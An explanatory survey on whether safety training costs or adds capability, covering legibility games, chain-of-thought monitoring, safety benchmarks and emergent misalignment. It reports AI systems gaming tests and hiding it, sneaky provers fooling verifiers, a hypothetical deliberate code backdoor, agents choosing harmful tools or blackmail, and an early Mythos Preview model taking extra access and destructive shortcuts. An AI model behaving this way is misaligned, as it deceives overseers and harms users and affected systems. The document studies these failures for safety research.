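Later developers found that they could build strong reasoning models without step labels. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) points out that the standard method rewards only correct answers and proper formatting. OpenAI may have trained o1, AE Studio's example of step rewards, in the same way. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the training of reasoning models in general as a search for chains of thought that lead to a high-reward final answer. That sounds closer to outcome supervision, though it doesn't settle how OpenAI trained o1.

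### Provers, verifiers and the legibility tax

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's reasoning hard to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several different ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

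To keep the solutions legible, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Instructions tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier studies right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains against this verifier. In its helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in its sneaky role for wrong ones.

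The next verifier then trains on the new solutions too, so it sees the mistakes that fooled its predecessor. In the most successful version, the prover's reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} sV' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $V'$ is how far the verifier's score is above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The sign $s$ is +1 if the solution suits the prover's role and −1 if it doesn't.

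When the helpful prover's solution scores 0.5 above average, the prover earns 0.5 if the solution is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong. For a solution that scores below average, the prover loses a full point, even if the solution is right. The prover can therefore lose more from an unconvincing right answer than from a convincing wrong one, which may help explain why this training sacrificed some accuracy. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but with that reward the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

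With the successful reward, the sneaky prover needed more training each round to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, although the prover was now far more accurate. People had never taken part in the training, so making solutions legible to a small model had also made them more legible to people. The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot, but the researchers describe that part of the human study as potentially flawed.

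The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computation, or somewhat more. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a tenth of that. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

A model trained only for correctness still solved more problems than the helpful prover, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 80% for the model trained only for correctness and 60% for the helpful prover, a tax of 20 percentage points. Compared with the original model, the tax is negative, because the helpful prover was more accurate and equally legible.

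Whether 20 points is too much depends on what readers do with the solutions. As an invented example, suppose each model solves 100 problems, and a reader uses only the solutions that look right:

| | Trained for correctness | Trained for legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 80 | 60 |
| Solutions the reader judges correctly | 70% | 90% |
| Right solutions used | 56 | 54 |
| Wrong solutions used | 6 | 4 |

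A reader who checks the solutions accepts two fewer right ones and two fewer wrong ones from the legible model. The legible model is therefore better for that reader if using a wrong solution does more harm than using a right one does good. A reader who trusted every solution would use 40 wrong ones from the legible model and only 20 from the other, so the legible model's lower accuracy is worth accepting only if somebody checks its solutions.

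### Rewriting a finished answer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating a model's reasoning from the proof it presents. Kim and Lee do this with two models. They train a solver only to be correct, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check.

The translator plays a similar game. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct one so that it can avoid it. The faithful translator doesn't have to find the answer, so learning to write clearly shouldn't make it worse at mathematics.

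Kim and Lee used small models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator. On 1,024 grade-school problems, their accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy loss almost disappeared. The single prover may have been an unusually weak comparison. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused some of its loss of accuracy.

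The study did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, though the translations did become shorter and better organised. Whether they are easier to check matters because the solver was wrong 43% of the time, and a faithful translator keeps those wrong answers. Readers benefit if the translation makes errors easier to see, but they may trust wrong answers more if it only makes every solution look tidier. The translator also has to write a second solution to every problem, so some of the alignment tax becomes extra computation instead of lost accuracy.

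A translation can't show how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish making a solution easy to verify from explaining how a model arrived at it. A customer with a mathematics problem may only need a solution that can be verified, but an overseer who wants to know whether a model cheated needs evidence about its reasoning.

### How monitorable current models are

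OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another AI model, and for reasoning models it reads the chain of thought. It might look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a model rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). They rate only correct answers to hard problems, where the answering model probably had to write down its reasoning to succeed.

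Emmons and colleagues found that five reasoning models scored between 97% and 100% for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. These scores are much higher than the unintelligible solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment would suggest. The tests differ, since Emmons and colleagues used a model as the rater and gave it no 45-second limit. Still, the scores indicate that developers had obtained readable reasoning without giving up strong performance. Emmons and colleagues caution that the scores describe a model's default behaviour, and don't show whether monitoring would work on a model that was trying to mislead.

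OpenAI tested monitorability more directly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three groups:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
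- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model hacked its reward.

One measure of a monitor's success multiplies the share of relevant cases it catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI called most leading models "fairly monitorable", but monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether sycophancy shows up in the reasoning.

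### The monitorability tax

If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, an overseer might want a smaller model that has to reason for longer. OpenAI tested this by training a family of models whose pre-training computation varied by a factor of about 100. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more computation when it ran, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

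OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability, which is measured from a different baseline. Suppose a large model scores 70 with one unit of computation and 73 with three, while a small model needs three units to score 70. The small model's tax is 200% more computation for a developer who had planned to use one unit, and 3 points of capability for one who was already willing to use three.

Users would also wait longer for the small model's answers, and OpenAI left this delay out of its comparison. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. It measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI expects that developers may have to accept the tax to use more capable models safely in high-stakes work.

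Follow-up questions may require less computation. After a model has answered, an overseer can ask whether it used a hint or did anything "sketchy", then read the reasoning it writes in response. OpenAI's preliminary results suggest that this improves monitoring, particularly when the model had reasoned only briefly. Only the answers that somebody wants to investigate need extra computation. If a developer questioned the model about 1 answer in 100, and each investigation used as much computation as the original answer, the average computation per answer would rise by 1%.

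### Monitorability as a by-product

Ordinary training sometimes makes a model easier to monitor. OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two of its large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. Xiong and colleagues looked for the causes of such gains by training two small reasoning models, with about 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of data. They rewarded only correct answers and formatting. To measure monitorability, they mostly added hints to questions and checked whether a monitor could detect the hints' influence in the chain of thought.

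The table shows the average gain in monitorability for both models, on a 0-to-1 scale like that of OpenAI's measure. The later figures are measured from the highest point reached in the first 300 steps.

| Training data | First 300 steps | Next 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
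| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following data helped most at first, and it also helped later in training. The researchers trained models on the other three subjects, then trained them further on instruction-following alone. The 4-billion-parameter model reached a monitorability of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a version trained without such data. The smaller model reached 0.57, compared with 0.42. A developer who already trains models to follow instructions might therefore gain some monitorability as a side effect.

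But capability and monitorability were only weakly correlated, and the direction of the correlation varied with the model and the subject. Training on science alone made the 4-billion-parameter model slightly less monitorable in science and much less so in code. Letting models write longer responses during training sometimes raised their performance but reduced the gain in monitorability. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding about longer reasoning, which concerned how long models reasoned after training.

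It is also unclear how much these gains help an overseer understand a model's real reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose mainly as the models' responses became more predictable and the models paid more attention to the prompt. The answers did not depend more on the written reasoning. A monitor might therefore get better at detecting a hint's influence without getting a fuller account of how the model reached its answer.

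### Training for monitorability

Developers can try to reward monitorability rather than rely on it arising as a by-product. But if the reward comes from a monitor, a model may learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* by rewarding chains of thought that are informative about the model's own output. Their method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

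The model first answers each prompt $n$ times. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability of output $i$ after chain of thought $k$, and $L_i$ the length of that output. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}, \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\dots+p_{in}}{n}.$$

Here $p_{ii}$ is how likely the output is after its own chain of thought, and $\bar p_i$ is how likely it is on average after all the chains written for that prompt.

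Suppose there are four chains, and an output has an 80% probability after its own chain and almost zero after the other three. The average is 20%, so the reward before dividing by length is log 4, or about 1.39. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain wouldn't help predict the output.

Anwar and colleagues apply this training mainly to the least informative chains. They also limit how much the training can change the outputs that follow a given chain. Without that limit, a model could earn the reward by developing a private code in which its chains predict its outputs but mean nothing to a reader.

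One experiment measured what an ordinary developer would give up for legible reasoning. The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which saves computation. A model then rated GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought using Emmons and colleagues' scales for legibility and coverage. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss, raising the score to about 3.66, and kept 80.2% of the reduction in reasoning length.

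Suppose, using invented lengths, that the first stage shortened a typical chain from 1,000 tokens to 500 and the second lengthened it to about 600. That would be a 20% tax on reasoning computation relative to the shortened model, but still 40% less computation than the original used. The results on other subjects were less favourable. On AIME, the mathematics competition, the training recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability and gave up more than a quarter of the savings.

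Anwar and colleagues report that accuracy held steady or improved on AIME and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The tax therefore seems to be extra computation rather than a reduced ability to solve problems. The increase in length could be larger for models that had not been trained to be brief. GPT-OSS-120B's average reasoning chain on GPQA-Diamond grew from 71 sentences to 81 under a strict limit on changes to its outputs, and to 115 under a looser one.

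Another experiment found what seems to be a very large negative tax, but in a model that the researchers had deliberately damaged. They trained a coding model to cheat on tests and conceal the cheating, then applied their method. Genuine solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. A monitor also caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%, with few false alarms. These results show that the method can repair this kind of damage, but they provide little evidence of what it would do for a normal product.

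In a similar experiment, GPT-OSS-120B initially denied product defects 0.7% of the time in customer support. After researchers trained it to deny them, it did so in 55.6% of the relevant cases. The new training lowered this to 24.5%, still well above the original rate, and made most of the remaining denials easy to detect.

The method also helped a small, undamaged reasoning model. Across three safety benchmarks, two monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points better at telling from the chain of thought whether a response would be safe. Unsafe responses became less common on two benchmarks and stayed about as common on the third. These results suggest that developers can deliberately improve monitorability, but Anwar and colleagues have yet to test whether the gains last through further training or extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

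### When legibility pays

Legible reasoning is useful to users who have to judge an answer before relying on it. A programmer who will maintain code needs to understand it, and an engineer may need to defend a calculation to a colleague. These users might accept a slower model, or even a somewhat less accurate one, if it made errors easy to find. Someone who can test an answer directly, for instance by trying a password reset, has little need for a clear derivation.

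Monitorability mostly benefits overseers. Developers may show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, while the monitor reads the full chain of thought. Users can't get the same information by questioning the model directly. When OpenAI tested follow-up questions, monitoring improved less if the monitor saw only the model's answer than if it also saw the reasoning behind it.

Users benefit indirectly if a developer finds reward hacking in a coding model and fixes it. But longer reasoning means higher prices or slower answers on every request, and users can't easily tell whether it has made the model safer. A developer competing on price and speed therefore has a reason to shorten the reasoning, even if this makes the model harder to oversee.

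The incentives are better when the customer is also the overseer. A bank that lets an AI agent move money has to know why the agent made a transfer, and it bears much of the loss if nobody notices a bad one. It may gladly pay for reasoning that its staff or software can monitor. But if a failure would mainly hurt people outside the bank, the bank will be willing to pay only part of what monitoring is worth.

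## Whether the gains are in safety or in usability

Claiming a negative alignment tax requires two measurements, one showing that a model became more useful and another showing that it became more aligned. If both measure how well the model does what users want, they will rise together whatever the developer did. For example, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, which could be evidence of usefulness or of alignment, but counting it as both makes the tax negative by definition.

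Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, call this conception of alignment Task Reliability. On this view, a system is aligned if it does what people want from it, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. A model therefore becomes more aligned when it gets better at chess or translation, or when its developer makes it larger.

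Some researchers avoid this by defining alignment as what a system is trying to do. By that definition, a weak chess program that tries to win is as aligned as a strong one. But researchers have to infer what a language model is trying to do from its behaviour, and most behaviour also depends on skill.

### Brilliant code with a backdoor

A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* thought that usefulness and alignment measured similar things in this context, since a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. To show what a positive alignment tax would look like, the commenter imagined a case where the two differ. A base model usually doesn't do what it is asked, but with the right prompt and some luck it writes professional-looking code. Sometimes that code contains a subtle backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) that is clearly not accidental. After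 RLHF, the model reliably writes code that looks like a novice's and has no backdoors.

In a simpler version, one model always writes brilliant code with a hidden backdoor, and another writes mediocre code without one. Few common measures would rank the mediocre model as safer:

- Functional tests run the code and check its output. The brilliant model does better, because its backdoor stays shut during testing.
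- Users prefer the brilliant model, because all they see is clean code that works.
- Refusal tests show no difference. Both models accept ordinary programming requests, and both might decline to write malware.
- Tests of factual knowledge have no bearing on the code.
- An honesty test such as MASK could separate the models, but only if a tester asked about the code and could establish what each model believed about it.

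Even a count of security flaws could favour the wrong model, because novices leave accidental holes in their code. Jha and colleagues separate harms caused by incompetence, such as these holes, from harms caused by misdirected competence, such as the backdoor. A more skilled model leaves fewer accidental holes, but it can also hide a deliberate one better.

### How *Safetywashing* measured the overlap

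Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how far published safety benchmarks measure general capability. They began by reducing each model's capability to a single number:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K.
2. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more because of its units.
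3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most.

If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}.$$

This single score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

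The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When no models tie, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. If four models have the same order on both lists, except that the top two swap places, the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

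For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 0.4 as low. In their results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Preferences of users or judges (Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
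| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on oversight (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Older tests with misleading or altered text (ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++) | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Avoiding bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, or prompts that get round refusals (three kinds) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
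| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including the preference tests, which are closest to what RLHF trains for. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so a developer can get a good "alignment" score there without any alignment training.

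Two groups of results in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. GPQA was designed to provide hard questions for experiments in which people supervise a model that knows more than they do, so a high score was not meant to show that a model is safe. *Safety Tax* used it to measure reasoning. The negative correlation for WMDP is almost automatic, because a model loses safety points for knowing biology, chemistry and computer security.

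The choice of formula can matter as much as the property being measured. When the researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96. When they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 0.20. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second has 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, using the simplest version of the score, where lower is better. A developer using the Brier score could therefore report better "calibration" after only making a model more accurate.

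Chat models had an average error 11.5% higher than base models on the measure that separates calibration from accuracy. People often cite the training that turns base models into assistants as an example of a negative alignment tax, but it seems to have made this aspect of honesty worse.

### Later models and agents

*Safetywashing* covers models released up to 2024, but later work has found broadly similar results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in their main analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The findings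 held for models released both before and after October 2024.

BBQ, a test of bias, is one example. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report with new commercial models.

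Refusal was an exception to the overlap with capability. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, and neither kind of test measured only general ability. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks correlated more strongly when both used a language model as the judge. If the same judge rates an answer's helpfulness and its safety, a polished style might raise both ratings, which could create a spurious negative tax.

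For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, capability predicts safety less consistently. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined MMLU and GPQA into a capability score. This score correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the comparison from 21 models to 40, so these results don't establish that more capable models behave worse. Similarly capable models from different developers also differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices matter.

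Two of the agent benchmarks in the study have scoring problems that could mislead a developer. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe, and the main score combines the share of unsafe records it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that answers "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored best of 18 models on AgentHarm but had the second-lowest GPQA score, so its rank may reflect good refusals or poor skills.

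Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.61 points on capability but only 0.11 on avoiding harm.

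*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. But half of that score came from not knowing hazardous biology, so capable models were bound to lose points. Refusal rates alone seemed to be independent of hazardous knowledge.

### What a correlation leaves open

A strong correlation with capability is a reason to distrust a benchmark as evidence of safety progress, but it doesn't show that a particular technique adds no safety. For example, a new training method could raise every model's score on a safety test by 10 points without changing the models' ranking or the test's correlation with capability, even if that correlation were 1.

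Correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the *Safetywashing* researchers, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and may have had more safety work, which could explain some of the correlation. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation might become positive. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not hold for later models.

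A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure a real hazard. False medical advice harms patients, whether the developer corrects it with a larger model or with special training. In such cases, the *Safetywashing* argument is mainly about priorities, because a problem that shrinks as models improve needs less attention from safety researchers. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

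The post's long-term aim is surprisingly close to that of AE Studio, whose researchers want training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that models become safer as they improve. If such a method succeeded, the relevant safety benchmarks would correlate strongly with capability. But a benchmark could also show that correlation because it never measured safety, and the correlation alone can't distinguish the two cases.

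Testing the same model with and without a technique avoids much of this difficulty. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score may isolate calibration in such a comparison, but they doubt that researchers will consistently test this way, because researchers have ignored similar norms before. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind. In each task, an agent has a safe tool and a harmful one, and is told that both achieve the same result. The safe tool returns error messages while pressures such as deadlines or shortages increase. Using the harmful tool takes no special skill, so the agent's choice depends mainly on its inclinations. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose harmful tools 79% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini did so 15.8% of the time when the tools had alarming names and 59.3%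 when they had harmless-sounding names, although the warnings about their consequences were the same. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was a poor predictor of how often it chose the harmful tool.

### Reliability and obedience as part of safety

Defenders of the negative tax can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that reliability and obedience are part of safety. An agent that misinterprets an instruction can delete a company's files by accident. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Training an agent to follow instructions more reliably could therefore improve safety, even if every test of that reliability also measures capability.

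This is a good reply for accidents, but it doesn't cover other failures. Ren and colleagues add that a more capable system could do more harm if someone used it maliciously. The brilliant programmer in the thought experiment reliably does the task its user can see, but the backdoor is still there. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly reports that in several benchmarks, real agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, and that safety instructions in the prompt typically reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%.

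Jha and colleagues go further and argue that making a system more aligned in one sense can make it less aligned in another. Besides Task Reliability, they describe two other senses of alignment. Social Judiciousness means that a system doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends, such as polarisation. Takeover Avoidance means that a powerful system doesn't pursue outcomes people would reject, perhaps while hiding its aims until nobody can stop it.

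Reducing hallucinations helps users and limits misinformation. But someone worried about AI takeover might object that it also makes a system more competent, including at scheming, unless developers add specific countermeasures. Training a model to write inoffensive reasoning might please users while teaching it to hide its intentions. A recommendation system that gets as many clicks as its owner wants may be reliable at its task but bad for its audience.

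Jha and colleagues consider the objection that the aims rarely conflict in practice. They grant that some methods, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several aims at once. But they have found no published argument that the aims are broadly compatible, and they think anyone who claims this should supply one.

Their own case has a similar weakness, since it shows how conflicts could arise but not how often they do or how much they matter. One open question they list is how often work that reduces hallucinations also increases the abilities a model would need for scheming. Until researchers measure this, a negative tax on Task Reliability is weak evidence in either direction about the tax on Takeover Avoidance.

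### A test for a genuine negative tax

A claim that a technique has a negative alignment tax is much more convincing if the experiment behind it meets four conditions:

1. **A fixed baseline.** The comparison model has the same starting point and the same training, apart from the safety technique. For refusal training, the baseline is a model trained only to be helpful, rather than a base model.
2. **Equal compute.** Both models use the same amount of computation in training and in use. Otherwise the extra computation might explain the gain.
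3. **A safety measure that capability doesn't explain.** Making a model larger or more knowledgeable should not be enough to improve the score.
4. **A value measure that doesn't count the safety behaviour itself.** If users' approval of polite refusals is the evidence of safety, the same approval can't also be the evidence of value.

The calibrated reward that Damani and colleagues tested is a good candidate because they measured accuracy and calibration separately. Their experiment meets the first condition because only the reward differed between the two models.

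It doesn't meet the second. On HotpotQA, the calibrated model used about 2.7 times as many tokens as the ordinary model, and 23% more even without its analysis of uncertainty.

The third condition holds well on HotpotQA. Calibration improved greatly there while accuracy fell slightly, so greater capability can't explain the improvement. Calibration error also had little correlation with accuracy across the chat models in *Safetywashing*.

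For the fourth condition, accuracy is a suitable measure of value because it gives no credit for stating confidence honestly. Accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points on average across the four comparisons. A score that subtracted points for confident errors would probably show a clear gain. Users who want cautious answers would benefit from that gain, but counting it as value would count the same improvement in calibration twice.

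On these figures, the calibrated reward has a small positive tax, mostly in extra computation. The tax could still be negative, because confidence scores help users combine several attempts at a question. A fair trial would give both models the same token budget, so the ordinary model would get about 27 attempts for every 10 by the calibrated one. If the calibrated model's combined answers were still correct more often, the result would meet all four conditions.

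## Whether better everyday behaviour lowers the risk of catastrophe

A technique that met all four conditions would make a model more useful and improve its score on one measure of safety. For AE Studio's fourth premise to hold, the safety gained must also protect against the failures that matter most. Researchers can rarely observe catastrophic failures, so the premise depends on a link between how a model behaves in ordinary work and how it would behave if it had the chance to do great harm.

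### How narrow habits can spread

The best evidence for such a link comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in situations the training never covered (Betley et al., 2025). In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) produced this effect with examples such as risky financial advice, and their models showed harmful tendencies on other subjects too.

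Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment from narrow training spreads broadly but unevenly. They tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow behaviour just as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how it would do on particular questions afterwards, so the spread may follow tendencies that the model already has.

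Reward hacking annoys customers, because a coding agent that rigs its tests hasn't fixed the bug. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train it away. If this kind of misbehaviour can lead to worse misconduct, doing so might prevent that too.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes emergent misalignment from a simpler kind, direct misalignment. In direct misalignment, training rewards a bad behaviour and the model repeats it in similar situations, for instance by writing code that passes a customer's tests but doesn't work. In emergent misalignment, a fault that may be fairly harmless leads to different and possibly more dangerous behaviour.

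In November 2025, Anthropic studied how reward hacking could cause emergent misalignment, using Claude Sonnet 4 models. It produced misaligned models in this and related work, but did not find that small changes to its production training readily made a model coherently or subtly misaligned. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than the models in the study.

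Good behaviour may also generalise. When Anthropic's staff first tried Mythos Preview, it sometimes gave itself extra access to systems or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. It deliberately made them unlike both its safety tests and the work in which staff had seen the behaviour, so any improvement in that work would have to come from generalisation. Anthropic found that the finished model still sometimes took worrying steps to get round obstacles, but it had seen active concealment only rarely, and only in earlier versions.

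### Cures that may leave the cause in place

Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting to defend against emergent misalignment. During training, it tells the model that a particular hack is allowed. The idea is that a model which hacks with permission doesn't learn to break rules, so the hacking is less likely to lead to other misconduct.

If this works, reducing reward hacking is partly separate from preventing it from leading to other bad behaviour. The wider damage would depend on what the hack teaches the model about rules, as well as on how often the model hacks. A developer could prevent that damage while the hacking continued. In principle, they could also train away the hacking that customers complain about but leave in place any other bad behaviour it had already caused.

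Tests may also miss the settings where a model still behaves badly. The most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview appeared during complex work inside Anthropic rather than in the company's evaluation suite. A model that behaves well in conversation or short tasks may behave differently when it works alone for hours with access to other people's systems.

Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that consistency training, a common method, fixes some faults and makes others worse. It trains a model to give consistent answers, for example by having it generate several and training it on the one in which it has most confidence. Developers like the method because it needs few human labels, and similar methods have helped to train Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. Customers also want an assistant that gives the same answer to the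 same question.

The researchers deliberately introduced one of four faults into copies of seven open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, producing 108 faulty models. They then applied seven consistency methods. The two methods that worked best on reward hacking reduced it in 80% of runs, and the two that worked best on emergent misalignment reduced it in 74–76%. But every method usually made sycophancy worse, reducing it in only 12–42% of runs. The fourth fault, a reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, changed little.

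Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that are brittle and strengthens those that are stable. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a method trains a model on whichever of two responses, good or bad, is more common in three attempts. If the model gives the bad response 20% of the time, the chance that it wins the vote is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104,$$

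so training on the winners pushes the fault down towards 10%. If the model gives the bad response 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 65%, and the fault grows.

For methods that pick the answer with the highest score, the researchers similarly proved that picking more selectively makes misalignment worse if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned. In their experiments, much of the improvement in brittle faults came from training the models on their own answers without any selection, which indicates that this rule isn't the whole explanation.

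A model that steadily pursued an unwanted aim might resemble the sycophantic models more than the reward-hacking ones. Making it a more consistent product could then entrench the aim. Africa and Mani did not test this, and they studied only a mild form of sycophancy, in which models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. But their results give good reason not to assume that training that removes visible, erratic faults also removes stable ones.

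### Claude Mythos Preview and the mountain guide

In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can still put clients in more danger, because they hire the guide for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

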